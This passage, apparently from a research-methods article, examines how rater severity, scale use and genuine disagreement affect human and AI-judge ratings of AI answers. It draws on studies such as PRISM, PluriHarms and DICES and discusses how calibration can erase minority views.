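The table uses plain averages instead of log-odds to keep the arithmetic simple. With one severity for both systems, L is 1 point harsher than average, and the correction preserves L's 2-point preference for Q. With separate severities, L counts as 2 points too harsh on P and not harsh on Q, and the preference disappears. If R10 simply disliked the summaries from the human-feedback system, the correction would have given that system back the points R10 took off.

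The rubric left room for such dislikes. It capped the accuracy score at 5 if the summary contained anything that was not in the article, but for overall quality, raters could also consider anything else they felt was important. A low accuracy score may mean that a rater noticed more errors, while a low overall quality score may reflect taste, and the model counts both toward the same severity estimate.

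It is also unclear how much a constant severity could have distorted the raw ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A rater who was equally harsh on all 19 would have lowered every system's average by about the same amount, without changing the ranking. However, 19 summaries of 639 articles make 12,141, nearly twice the number of ratings in the dataset, so coverage must have been less complete than they report. A correction was needed if harsh raters scored some systems more often than others. Otherwise, the change in ranking must come mostly from severities that varied by system, from the thresholds or from the nineteen zeros.

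Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a "proof-of-concept rather than a definitive measurement analysis" and want the method tried on a larger set of ratings. Their study shows that the choice of rater model can change which AI system ranks first. It gives much weaker evidence that the adjusted ranking is correct, because they had no outside measure of summary quality to check it against.

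### When every rater scores everything

Raters can differ greatly in severity without affecting a comparison. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 148 teams of three to design products and varied when each team could use an AI assistant. Two industry experts and two doctoral researchers scored the creativity of every proposal, mostly on 1-to-7 scales.

| Rater | Average score | Estimated rater effect |
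|---|---|---|
| A (industry expert) | 3.05 | −1.37 |
| B (doctoral researcher) | 4.19 | −0.24 |
| C (doctoral researcher) | 5.10 | +0.67 |
| D (industry expert) | 5.36 | +0.94 |

(These are not the A to D of the earlier examples. A negative effect here means lower scores, the reverse of the sign in the Rasch model.)

Krippendorff's alpha for the creativity scores was 0.03, which indicates almost no agreement, mainly because alpha counts differences in raters' overall score levels as disagreement. The raters' scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55, so the raters ranked the teams somewhat alike.

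Huang and colleagues estimated the rater effects and removed them, and no team's score changed. The four effects add up to zero, and every team had the same four raters, so the corrections cancelled out in each team's average. The same cancellation protects totals from mean-centring. With complete data, the two methods are nearly the same. Subtracting the average of the four raters' levels from each rater's level gives the estimated effects to within rounding.

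The main finding doesn't depend on why Rater A's scores were so low. Teams that had the assistant while generating ideas scored 0.36 points higher than teams that had it while choosing among them. The difference stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 whichever rater Huang and colleagues left out, and each of the four raters scored the first group higher.

The problem would return if a company instead wanted to know whether the proposals were good enough to develop. A's average would suggest that they were mediocre, and D's that they were fairly good. A may be a harsh marker or may really have thought the proposals were mediocre, and an effect of −1.37 is equally compatible with both.

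### Diagnostics that bear on the question

Rater models come with checks for scores that a constant severity does not explain, and these checks can reveal more than the severity estimate does.

**Fit statistics** compare each score with the one the model expects from that rater for that answer. Two common versions, infit and outfit, average the squared differences, scaled so that a value near 1 means the rater's scores differ from the expected ones about as much as the model predicts. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses the conventional range of 0.5 to 1.5. A rater above this range may be careless, or may have consistent tastes that other raters do not share.

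Fit statistics can identify raters whose scores the model predicts poorly, but they do not detect general dissatisfaction. If someone finds every answer 1 unit worse than other people do, the model assigns that person a severity of 1 and then predicts their scores as well as anyone else's. Good fit therefore does not indicate whether a severe rater likes the answers less or only scores them more harshly.

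Rater-by-item interactions let a rater's severity differ from one question or criterion to another. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used them to study how nine AI models judge hate speech. The models answered ten questions about each of 70 social media comments, such as whether it was insulting, whether it called for violence and whether it was hate speech overall. In 30 of the 90 model-question pairs, the model's severity on that question differed significantly from its general severity.

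All nine models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general severity predicted, but most were less likely than predicted to rate a comment as dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. After reading the comments with the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the most serious questions literally and the overall label broadly. Estimating a single severity for each model would have averaged out this difference in interpretation.

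When people rate AI answers, the same check could show the criteria on which a rater is unusually severe, but researchers would still need to ask the rater why. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists about their ratings. They traced the largest gap to one psychiatrist who gave high marks for boundaries only when an answer stated that it came from an AI, which reflects a different opinion about what makes a good answer.

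Rater-by-group interactions do the same for categories of answers, such as topics, languages or the systems that wrote them. Sachdeva and Boudol examined nine models' ratings of 5,990 comments, grouped by the people the comments targeted. In 82 of the 126 model-group pairings, the model was significantly stricter or more lenient than its general severity implied. For instance, all nine rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the statistical model predicted.

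Sachdeva and Boudol present this as a test for bias, which is reasonable for an AI model that is meant to treat groups alike. But if a similar test showed that human rater B is severe only on AI answers about B's own region, B may know enough to see that those answers are wrong.

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, give each rater a separate severity for each subject they score. They note that the standard model assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater's severity stays the same across subjects. When a rater scores a subject on several criteria, the separate severity captures the extent to which the rater scores that subject low or high on all of them.

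In the terms used here, this would capture much of tᵢⱼ, a rater's particular taste for an answer. Mignemi and colleagues call it a "systematic bias" and describe raters with large values as inconsistent. That suits their settings, which include medical diagnosis and exams. But in ratings of AI answers, a person with strong, stable preferences would get the same label as an erratic one.

Another part of their model gives better evidence of scale use by estimating whether a rater's score depends on the quality of the previous subject, and whether the rater gets better or worse at telling subjects apart over a session. If answers come in random order and a rater marks one down because the answer before it was excellent, the lost points probably reflect how the rater used the scale at that moment.

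None of these checks can tell whether the constant part of a rater's severity comes from harshness or from real dissatisfaction. Suppose B marks no more harshly than anyone else, but finds answers on one topic 3 units worse than other raters do and answers on another topic 1 unit worse. The model estimates a severity of 2, plus an interaction of 1 unit harsher on the first topic and 1 unit more lenient on the second. The interaction shows that B's opinion differs between the topics, but not that B is dissatisfied with both. The estimates would be identical for a rater who marks 2 units more harshly than others and finds the answers 1 unit worse than they do on the first topic and 1 unit better on the second.

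### AI judges as raters

Developers increasingly use AI models in place of human raters, and researchers have begun to apply the same statistical methods to AI raters. *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) compared ten AI models with expert human raters on two kinds of writing task. The researchers favoured three of the AI models for their accuracy, reliability and smaller rater effects. Later studies have found very large differences in severity.

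Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI judges score the same 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is marked out of 1,000. Compared with the human scores, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points higher and the most severe 189 points lower. Yet all 12 judges' scores had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation alone would not notice the 219-point difference in average score.

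Trained human raters can differ much less in severity than AI judges. On four sets of English essays, the gap between the most lenient and the most severe AI judge was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two human raters for each set differed by about 1%.

Sunkavalli also tested a correction for severity. Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced the judges' typical error against the human scores from 191 points to 160. Some of the remaining error is in the human scores, but much of it is disagreement about particular essays, which subtracting a constant cannot remove. The judges were also relatively harder on good essays than on weak ones in two of the four English sets, and relatively easier on them in another, so no single offset would have been right for all of a judge's scores.

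Researchers can have an AI judge score the same material again after changing one thing. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to rate comments as hateful. For one of them, the odds of moving a rating up a step fell by almost half. Question order has no bearing on how hateful a comment is, so this shift is clearly a change in how the models used the scale. It shows how much severity can change for an irrelevant reason, but not how much of the original severity was irrelevant.

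Updating a judge can have a similar effect. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6, scores for the same essays fell by 133 points on average, while the correlation with human scores barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.53. The newer version was stricter but about as good at ranking essays the way people do. A team that switched versions halfway through a project could easily mistake the drop in scores for a decline in the writing.

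Cong and colleagues compared human and AI ratings of the same 1,600 news summaries after adjusting for rater severity. They fitted one Rasch model to scores from eight human raters and another to scores from 17 AI judges. The two models' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when the analysis included only the three human experts and the seven largest AI judges.

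Cong and colleagues then measured how far the scores for each summary, on each criterion, differed from the models' predictions. These deviations were only weakly correlated between human raters and AI judges (0.15). The AI judges' scores deviated most on factual consistency with the article, and the human raters' scores on coherence. The correlation was still only 0.17 when they fitted one model to all the raters together, so separate scales do not explain the result. They caution that deviations can reflect disagreement between raters or a poorly fitting model, as well as summaries that are hard to judge.

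Huang and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they had ten AI models score the product proposals that their four human raters had scored. The AI panel's scores for the teams correlated with the human scores at 0.61, and both panels rated teams with an assistant above teams without one. But the AI scores did not show the study's main finding, that having the assistant early was an advantage. Part of the gap arose because human raters gave lower scores to teams that submitted more proposals, while the AI models did so only about a third as strongly. Correcting the AI models for severity would not have recovered the finding, because they disagreed with the human raters about which teams had done better.

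## Ratings of AI answers by diverse people

When two people give the same AI answer different scores, part of the gap may be noise, which repeated ratings can measure. PRISM, the dataset behind the example of raters A and B, contains a few accidental repeats, which suggest that most of the disagreement between people is not noise. The repeats don't show whether that disagreement comes from how people use the scale or from genuine differences in preference.

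### How PRISM was made

Kirk and colleagues collected the data in November and December 2023. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, of whom 1,396 talked to AI models and rated the answers. They asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models, picked at random from 21, answered the participant's opening question, and the participant rated each answer on the slider with the hidden 1-to-100 scores. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, giving two answers at a time. Participants scored 68,371 answers in total.

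The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted people to apply their own standards. Participants therefore had no guidelines to misread, but each could judge by a different criterion.

Some scores may not reflect what the participant thought of the answer. Scores cluster at 50, where the slider stayed if the participant never moved it. Participants also went on to talk to whichever model they scored highest, and Kirk and colleagues can't rule out that some people gave a bad model the top score because it was more interesting to talk to.

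Although the participants came from many countries, they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. All of them spoke English and found the study through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

A survey before the conversations gives some evidence of genuine differences. Participants used a similar slider to rate the importance of various qualities in an AI model. They largely agreed about factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which had average ratings of 86 to 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed much more about whether a model should be aligned with values, which had an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Because the same people rated all these qualities, scale use alone is unlikely to explain the wider spread on values. But scores near the top of a scale have less room to vary, which probably explains some of the difference.

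### Identical answers, different scores

Some participants typed the same words and got the same reply, so a few pairs of prompt and answer have more than one rating. Kirk and colleagues found 40 pairs that at least two people had rated, with an average gap of 35.4 points between the highest and lowest scores. They also found 44 pairs that one person had rated more than once. For these, the gap averaged only 5.8 points, and half of the gaps were 1 point or less.

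These are some of the scores that different people gave to identical exchanges, rounded to whole numbers:

| Exchange | Scores |
|---|---|
| A greeting, answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 21, 50, 59, 64, 77, 79, 96, 100 |
| A greeting, answered with a promise to be concise | 1, 24, 100 |
| A question about whether God exists, answered "yes" | 17, 17, 71 |
| A question about the model's name, answered with its name | 85, 98 |
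| "Good morning", answered in kind | 93, 94 |

The averages of 35.4 and 5.8 are not quite comparable, because the gap between the highest and lowest score tends to grow with the number of raters, and 14 of the 40 pairs had three to eight raters. If scores follow a bell curve, two random people would differ by about 27 points on average, which is still nearly five times the gap between one person's own ratings.

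In the earlier model of a score, two ratings of the same answer by the same person share aⱼ, bⱼ and uᵢⱼ, so they can differ only because of noise. When different people rate the answer, all three terms can differ too. The gap between different people's ratings is much larger than the gap between one person's repeated ratings, so noise probably explains only a small part of it.

The exact figures are unreliable for several reasons. The samples are tiny, and many of the exchanges are greetings, which reveal little about how people judge advice or politics. People who type the same question may also be unusual in other ways. The most serious problem is that most of the repeats came side by side. Two versions of the same model would give identical answers to an opening question, and the participant, seeing both at once, could set the two sliders to match. The 5.8 points therefore measure how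 precisely people place a slider more than whether they would hold the same opinion the next day.

In a later experiment, *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) avoided self-selection by assigning 200 answers from PRISM's unguided conversations to new raters in the United States, who used the same kind of slider. About nine people scored each answer. The intraclass correlation, here the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers that raters agree on, was 0.24 for a single rating and 0.74 for the average of about nine. Roughly three quarters of the variation in single ratings therefore came from raters' levels, their particular tastes and noise. The experiment can't separate these sources because nobody scored an answer twice.

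The new raters' average score also differed from the original average by only 0.4 points. Writing the question doesn't seem to have made PRISM's participants harsher or more generous overall, although large differences in both directions could cancel out in the average.

### A stable habit also repeats

Having people rate the same answer twice can rule out a misclick, but a rater who marks harshly and one who dislikes the answer would both give the same low score again.

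The greetings come closer to separating differences in scale use from differences in preference. Few people have strong views on whether "How can I assist you today?" is a good reply to "hello", so a greeting resembles a calibration question. The eight scores, which range from 21 to 100, may therefore reflect different ideas of what the slider means. One person might give a greeting 100 because nothing is wrong with it, and another might give it 50 because there is nothing to praise. But the 21 could also come from someone who dislikes chatty machines, and others may have moved the slider without much thought.

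Researchers could check whether people who score greetings low also score everything else low. If they do, that would suggest a general tendency, but it could be either harsh marking or a dislike of AI models.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their data and suggest that, in hindsight, they could also have asked participants to rank the answers or say how much they would pay for them. A ranking would not show whether a participant was dissatisfied with all the answers. Amounts of money share a unit, but Robbins's problem would still apply, because a pound may not be worth the same to everyone.

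### Why the ranking of 21 models hardly changed

Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by raw scores and again after normalizing each participant's scores, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a Kendall's tau of 1.0. Kendall's tau compares how two rankings order each pair of items, and equals 1 when they order every pair the same way. The 21 models form 210 pairs, so a tau that rounds to 1.0 means at most five pairs changed order.

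PRISM's design makes this result likely whether the low scores came from harsh raters or dissatisfied ones. The software picked models at random for each opening question, and the average participant rated about 14 of the 21. Raters who gave low scores were therefore spread fairly evenly over the models and lowered all the averages by similar amounts. Random assignment and large numbers thus have approximately the same effect as complete data in the earlier proof about totals.

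Most answers in PRISM have only one rating, so individual answers don't have this protection. Rater A's raw score of 70 is above rater B's 20, but mean-centring reverses the order by changing A's score to −2.5 and B's to +7.5. Thousands of such reversals could occur with almost no change in the models' averages.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) also found a contrast between averages and single ratings in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, which treats PRISM's raw scores as a measure of satisfaction. They had an AI model read the conversations and predict the participants' ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.40 with single ratings, but 0.93 with the average ratings for each combination of model and conversation type, each based on about 1,000 ratings. Harshness, taste and noise have most of their effect on individual ratings.

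### What averages hide about minorities

A ranking can also stay the same while normalization erases a minority's dissatisfaction. Suppose that 90 raters like two models fairly well and 10 raters dislike both:

| | Model P | Model Q | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 90 raters | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Each of the 10 raters | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Average of all 100, raw | 74 | 67 | |
| Average of all 100, mean-centred | +3.5 | −3.5 | |

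P wins by 7 points on average with both raw and centred scores, so the ranking looks robust. But the 45-point gap in average score between the two groups appears only in the raw scores. If the gap is genuine, the 10 raters need better models, and a developer with only the centred scores would not know. The minority still prefers Q after centring, but the overall average doesn't show this with either set of scores.

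In PRISM, some groups ranked models differently. One version of Llama 2 ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Kirk and colleagues based these rankings on which answer each person scored higher, so harsh marking is unlikely to explain the differences. But the groups may have asked about different subjects, which some models may handle better than others.

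Score distributions, by contrast, differed very little between demographic groups. This is some evidence that no large group was much less satisfied than the others, unless a less satisfied group also scored more generously. The evidence is weaker for small communities, because their scores are pooled into broad categories such as "Asia".

In another analysis, Kirk and colleagues asked what happens when some people choose a model for everyone. They drew random samples of participants, let each sample pick its favourite model by average rating, and measured how well that model suited other people. They measured this in two ways:

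- **Mean rating** is the average score that people gave the model. It requires people to use the slider in the same way.
- **Mean choice** is how often people scored the model highest when it was among the models shown. It depends only on each person's own ordering.

Both measures gave similar results. Small samples were more likely to pick a poor model, and samples from one group tended to pick models that were worse for other people. When 100 white Americans chose the model, the US population as a whole did at least as well as when a representative sample chose, but non-white participants did worse. The most popular model in the US sample was the top choice only 45% of the time it appeared.

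The measures agree, which is good evidence that differences in how people use the scale did not produce these findings. But this doesn't show that the rating levels are comparable, because someone who finds all four answers poor still scores one highest. We therefore can't tell from mean choice whether every model serves a group with a low mean rating badly.

### Scores without a stable opinion

Some raters may have no opinion of the answer they are rating. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine ratings. They draw on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated replies.

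They divide ratings into four types. To illustrate them, they classified 44 cases from PRISM in which one person had given identical answers from the same model scores at least 15 points apart:

| Type | What the score reflects | Proposed treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real opinion, only the need to give a score | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
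| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or a fault in the task | Fix the task or screen the raters | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater's own values or tastes, even if not fully settled | Use it for training | 1 |

(These are not the 44 pairs in Kirk and colleagues' comparison, which included repeats with no gap at all.)

One person rated the same friendly greeting 10, 50 and 100, which Ghafouri and colleagues call a non-attitude. Another person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54. The researchers call this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem balanced at one time and evasive at another.

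The classification depends heavily on judgment. The researchers counted a score as a non-attitude largely because they could not think of a plausible preference about the content, so unsurprisingly all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, ended up in that category. They also acknowledge that, because they selected cases with large gaps, the sample cannot show how common each type is.

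Some of the gaps may come from sliders that participants never moved. Four of the nine PRISM cases that the paper describes include a score of exactly 50, which is the score an untouched slider would leave. After the opening question, participants saw two answers at a time from the same model, and these could be identical. A participant who moved one slider to 100 and ignored the other would leave scores of 100 and 50 without having changed their mind.

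Broukhim and colleagues offer firmer evidence that the way people encounter an answer affects their preference. They had one group read the answers and a separate group listen to them. The two groups' average scores favoured the same answer for only 53 of 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Averages of nine ratings are noisy, but a statistical test showed that the effect of listening varied between prompts by more than chance would explain.

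None of the four types covers a rater's consistent way of using the scale. A rater who always gives competent answers 40, because they reserve high scores for brilliant ones, would pass every consistency test. Their scores would then count as genuine preferences, including the part that comes from harsh marking.

### How often raters contradict themselves

The paper's figures for inconsistency range from 12% to 55%, largely because they count different things. Besides PRISM, the researchers used PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of requests to AI systems from 0 to 100.

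| Comparison | Pairs of ratings | Inconsistent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, main table | 683 | 136 | 20% |
| PRISM, appendix | 43,933 | 24,138 | 55% |
| PluriHarms, any gap of 15 points or more | 673 | 240 | 36% |
| PluriHarms, stricter count | 673 | 78 | 12% |

Both PRISM rows use the same thresholds for similarity and for the size of the gap. The larger pool probably includes different answers to the same question. PRISM has 42,306 pairs of competing answers from different models, close to the size of that pool. The 55% also hardly changes as the similarity threshold rises, although it should fall if differences between prompts caused the gaps. If this is right, most of the "inconsistent" pairs just reflect people preferring one answer to another.

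Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs. That figure seems to come from the larger pool as well, so it is poor evidence that typical raters contradict themselves half the time. The 20% figure is more relevant, though it too may include untouched sliders.

The 36% for PluriHarms has a similar flaw. It covers seven pairs of related requests, but the researchers considered only three pairs equivalent. In the other four, one request was meant to be more harmful, such as a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. By the definitions in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 large gaps came from raters who correctly scored the more harmful request higher. The stricter count leaves these out. It includes 47 gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent requests and 31 cases in which a rater scored the milder request more than 15 points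 higher.

Rewording a request changed some raters' scores a great deal. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across all raters, the two versions averaged 80 and 65. The same people scored both, so a fixed habit of harsh or lenient marking can't explain the difference. They may have reacted to the wording itself, or seen a difference in danger that the researchers did not.

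### More consistent raters saw more harm

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's, and raters' inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with their average harm scores. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two halves should have given similar scores on average.

Nobody rated the same request twice, so "inconsistent" has a different meaning here. The researchers sorted requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores varied as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Most raters had ratios below 1, so their scores followed the themes to some extent.

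A high ratio can come from careful distinctions as well as careless scoring. A rater who considers every request about self-harm dangerous will score them all high and look consistent, while one who sees danger only in the worst requests will give both low and high scores and look inconsistent, even if they would give exactly the same scores again. The second rater would also have a lower average, so the 13-point gap could reflect a real difference in how much people regard as harmful.

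Carelessness might produce the same gap, since random scores average near the middle of the scale and would pull down ratings of clearly harmful requests. Whatever the cause, removing the less consistent raters raises the harm scores, so it is not a neutral way to clean the data. In simulations with five raters per request, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the majority verdict on 17 requests.

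Proper repeats would be a better test of carelessness, and they are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between. At 50 cents a rating, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is harder in a study like PRISM. Its participants scored about 49 answers each, so 5% would be only two or three repeats.

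If raters of AI answers are like the survey respondents whose harshness changed considerably over about seven weeks, a long delay between ratings could also make a change in how they use the scale look like an unstable opinion.

### Different readings of "helpful"

Raters could each be perfectly consistent and still be judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical enough to act on. If all three scored a kind but vague reply to someone who had just lost a job, the second might give it 85 and the others 30, and all three might repeat their scores a month later.

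Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks cannot detect such differences. They recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criterion, or using statistical tests to check whether a question works differently in different groups. If raters want different things from an AI system, the system could adapt to each of them, but if they only read the question differently, the developer should rewrite it, for example by asking separately whether an answer is accurate, complete and supportive.

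Separate questions would show that the second rater gives high marks for support and low marks for completeness. They would still leave open how much each quality should count towards "helpful", because people who understand the word in the same way can care about different kinds of help.

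## When calibration makes the majority's standard the norm

A rater can be too harsh only relative to some standard. If the developer has not written one down, the standard is usually whatever the other raters do, so how harsh a rater seems depends partly on who else the developer hired. This matters little if raters differ only in how they use the scale, but if they disagree about the answers, calibration moves a minority's scores most of the way to the majority's.

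### Severity depends on the other raters

Suppose that ten raters score the same answers. Eight of them average 70 and two average 40, so the pool's average is (8 × 70 + 2 × 40) / 10 = 64. A correction that measures severity from this average counts the strict pair as 24 points too severe and the other eight as 6 points too lenient. Now suppose the developer had hired two of the lenient raters and eight of the strict ones:

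| Pool | Average | Strict raters (level 40) | Lenient raters (level 70) | A strict rater's 45, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 lenient, 2 strict | 64 | 24 too severe | 6 too lenient | 69 |
| 5 lenient, 5 strict | 55 | 15 too severe | 15 too lenient | 60 |
| 2 lenient, 8 strict | 46 | 6 too severe | 24 too lenient | 51 |

The raters' opinions are the same in every row, with a gap of 30 points between the two groups. How the correction divides that gap depends on the size of each group. If strict raters make up a share p of the pool, the correction treats them as (1 − p) × 30 points too severe and the lenient raters as p × 30 points too lenient, so the smaller group always gets the larger correction.

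Measuring from the median rater instead of the average makes the majority's standard the norm outright. The strict pair then counts as 30 points too severe, and the other eight count as exactly right. In the reversed pool, the strict raters count as exactly right and the lenient pair as 30 points too lenient.

As with mean-centring, the choice of reference doesn't affect which answer has the highest total. But it does matter if someone reads the corrected scores as absolute levels. If a developer treats 60 as the lowest acceptable score, a strict rater's 45 passes comfortably after correction in the first pool but fails in the third.

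If the strict raters are merely harsh markers, this only changes the units and does no harm, as long as the developer sets the pass mark on the same corrected scale. But if the answers really served those raters badly, all three corrections distort what they thought, and the first distorts it most.

A standard from outside the rater pool would not have this problem. Suppose these answers average 60 under a written rubric. The strict raters then score them 20 points too low and the lenient raters 10 points too high, no matter how many of each the developer hires.

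### Training, test questions and removing outliers

Raters can also develop a common standard before anyone fits a statistical model, because many projects train them together until they agree. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds that calibrate raters' understanding of the task, which should reduce misreadings. But they warn against pursuing agreement too far. They describe how researchers at UCLA, intent on getting their raters to agree about violence on television, ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have agreed with.

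Projects also hide test questions with fixed answers among the real ones to catch careless raters. Whether this favours the majority's standard depends on the questions. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) had native speakers of Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic label 6,731 YouTube comments as sexist or not, with three raters for each dialect. Every rater got at least 95% of the 450 test comments right, and the labels for these followed clearly from the guidelines. Yet the three Moroccan raters, who all read the same full set of Moroccan comments, called between 33% and 55% of that set sexist.

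Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that the raters may have had different thresholds for sexism and point out that clear cases don't test where the boundary lies. That is an advantage in an attention check, because strict and lenient raters can both pass. If the test comments had included religious advice about how women should dress, for example, the answer key would have depended on a threshold, and attentive raters with a different one would have failed.

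Recruitment has a similar effect. After a pilot in which some participants' labels differed markedly from the others', Bazaid and Zubiaga required raters to be nationals of the country who were born and living there. That suits a study of how each community judges sexism, but it also defines the community in a way that excludes an Egyptian who has moved abroad.

Removing outliers changes the standard most directly. Dropping the two strict raters from the first pool of ten raises its average from 64 to 70. If five people scored an answer 4, 3, 3, 1 and 0, HelpSteer2's rule of keeping the three closest scores would discard the 1 and the 0. Selecting raters by their own consistency, rather than by their agreement with others, can also change the majority label. In the simulation by Ghafouri and colleagues, it flipped 18.6% of majority harm labels.

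### DICES: differences between raters as information

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) took the opposite approach in *DICES Dataset* (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), collecting ratings to study how people differ. The part of the dataset they describe in detail has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers across age and racial groups, and each rater judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation.

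Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations with "yes", "no" or "unsure". A single "yes" meant the rater considered the conversation unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues avoid calling differences between raters "bias" because they don't want to assume that such differences should be removed.

An average can hide differences between groups of raters. A companion paper, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), describes a conversation in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that a history of racial violence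 makes Black raters more sensitive to the subject.

The majority label for this conversation is "unsafe", but a majority vote among the White raters alone would not have produced that label. The example shows that a label can depend on the mix of raters, but not how often this happens, because the groups are small and the researchers chose the example to illustrate a contrast.

The effect of a severity correction on this difference depends on how Black raters judged the other conversations. If they called more conversations unsafe in general, the correction would treat that tendency as a habit and remove it. If they differed only on subjects such as lynching, one correction per rater would leave most of the difference intact.

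Correcting for spread could erase a different pattern. Homan and colleagues found that raters of every racial group responded to how harmful a conversation was, but that Indigenous and South Asian raters were particularly sensitive to it. Raters who respond more strongly to harm will tend to have more spread-out scores, which z-scoring would shrink. (The finding about Indigenous raters rests on only ten people.)

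DICES also includes labels from experts who write safety guidelines and oversee evaluations. These differed from the majority label of ordinary raters on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and on 4% it was the reverse. Whether the ordinary raters were far too lenient or the experts too strict depends on which group is the reference. That choice depends on whether the developer wants to enforce the guidelines or find out what the public considers unsafe, so it can't be made from the ratings alone.

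Even in this project, Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues add that unusually frequent disagreement with other raters was also a warning sign, though the researchers inspected each flagged rater's answers by hand before removing anyone.

According to the published counts, the removals took out 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine raters. The men may have been less careful. Response times are good evidence of carelessness because they don't depend on anyone's opinion, but disagreement is weaker evidence. If some of the removed raters were sincere dissenters, their removal shifted the pool's standard towards that of the raters who stayed. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more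 work.

### The same ratings as severity

In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025) fitted the many-facet Rasch model to part of DICES. (The introduction describes senior scientists rating junior ones, but the abstract, methods and results concern DICES.) They picked five raters and 100 conversations at random and analysed six scores per conversation, coded 0 for "no", 1 for "unsure" and 2 for "yes".

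The raters' estimated severities ranged from −0.83 for rater R4 to 1.66 for rater R5. This is a difference of 2.49 log-odds, so R4's odds of moving up a step, towards reporting harm, were about 12 times R5's.

R5 was the "most severe" rater in the model's terms only because R5 gave lower scores than the other four raters. In an exam, a low score is bad for the candidate, but here it means that the chatbot did nothing wrong, so the "most severe" rater was the one who reported the least harm. R5 might have been close to average among four other randomly chosen raters.

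R5 doesn't seem to have been careless. All five raters' answers fitted the model acceptably, and each rater's scores correlated with the others' at 0.34 to 0.51. Niu and colleagues conclude that the raters consistently applied different standards, and they accept that the differences may be legitimate views about harm rather than errors. But they write that the severity estimates direct "calibration efforts precisely where needed" and that the model supports "equitable score adjustments".

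These positions conflict. Adjusting for severity would lower R4's harm scores and raise R5's, which is appropriate only if their differences are errors. If R4 noticed insults that the others missed, the adjustment would remove the kind of information DICES was built to collect. Niu and colleagues are right that the model can distinguish a consistently strict rater from an erratic one, but this distinction doesn't show that the strict rater's standard is an error.

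The raters' agreement also varied by question. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.62 for whether a conversation was political and only 0.03 for whether it broke safety policy. A clearer policy might resolve much of the disagreement about safety violations. A single severity value for each rater combines disagreements that better instructions could resolve with those they could not.

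### Models that treat agreement as competence

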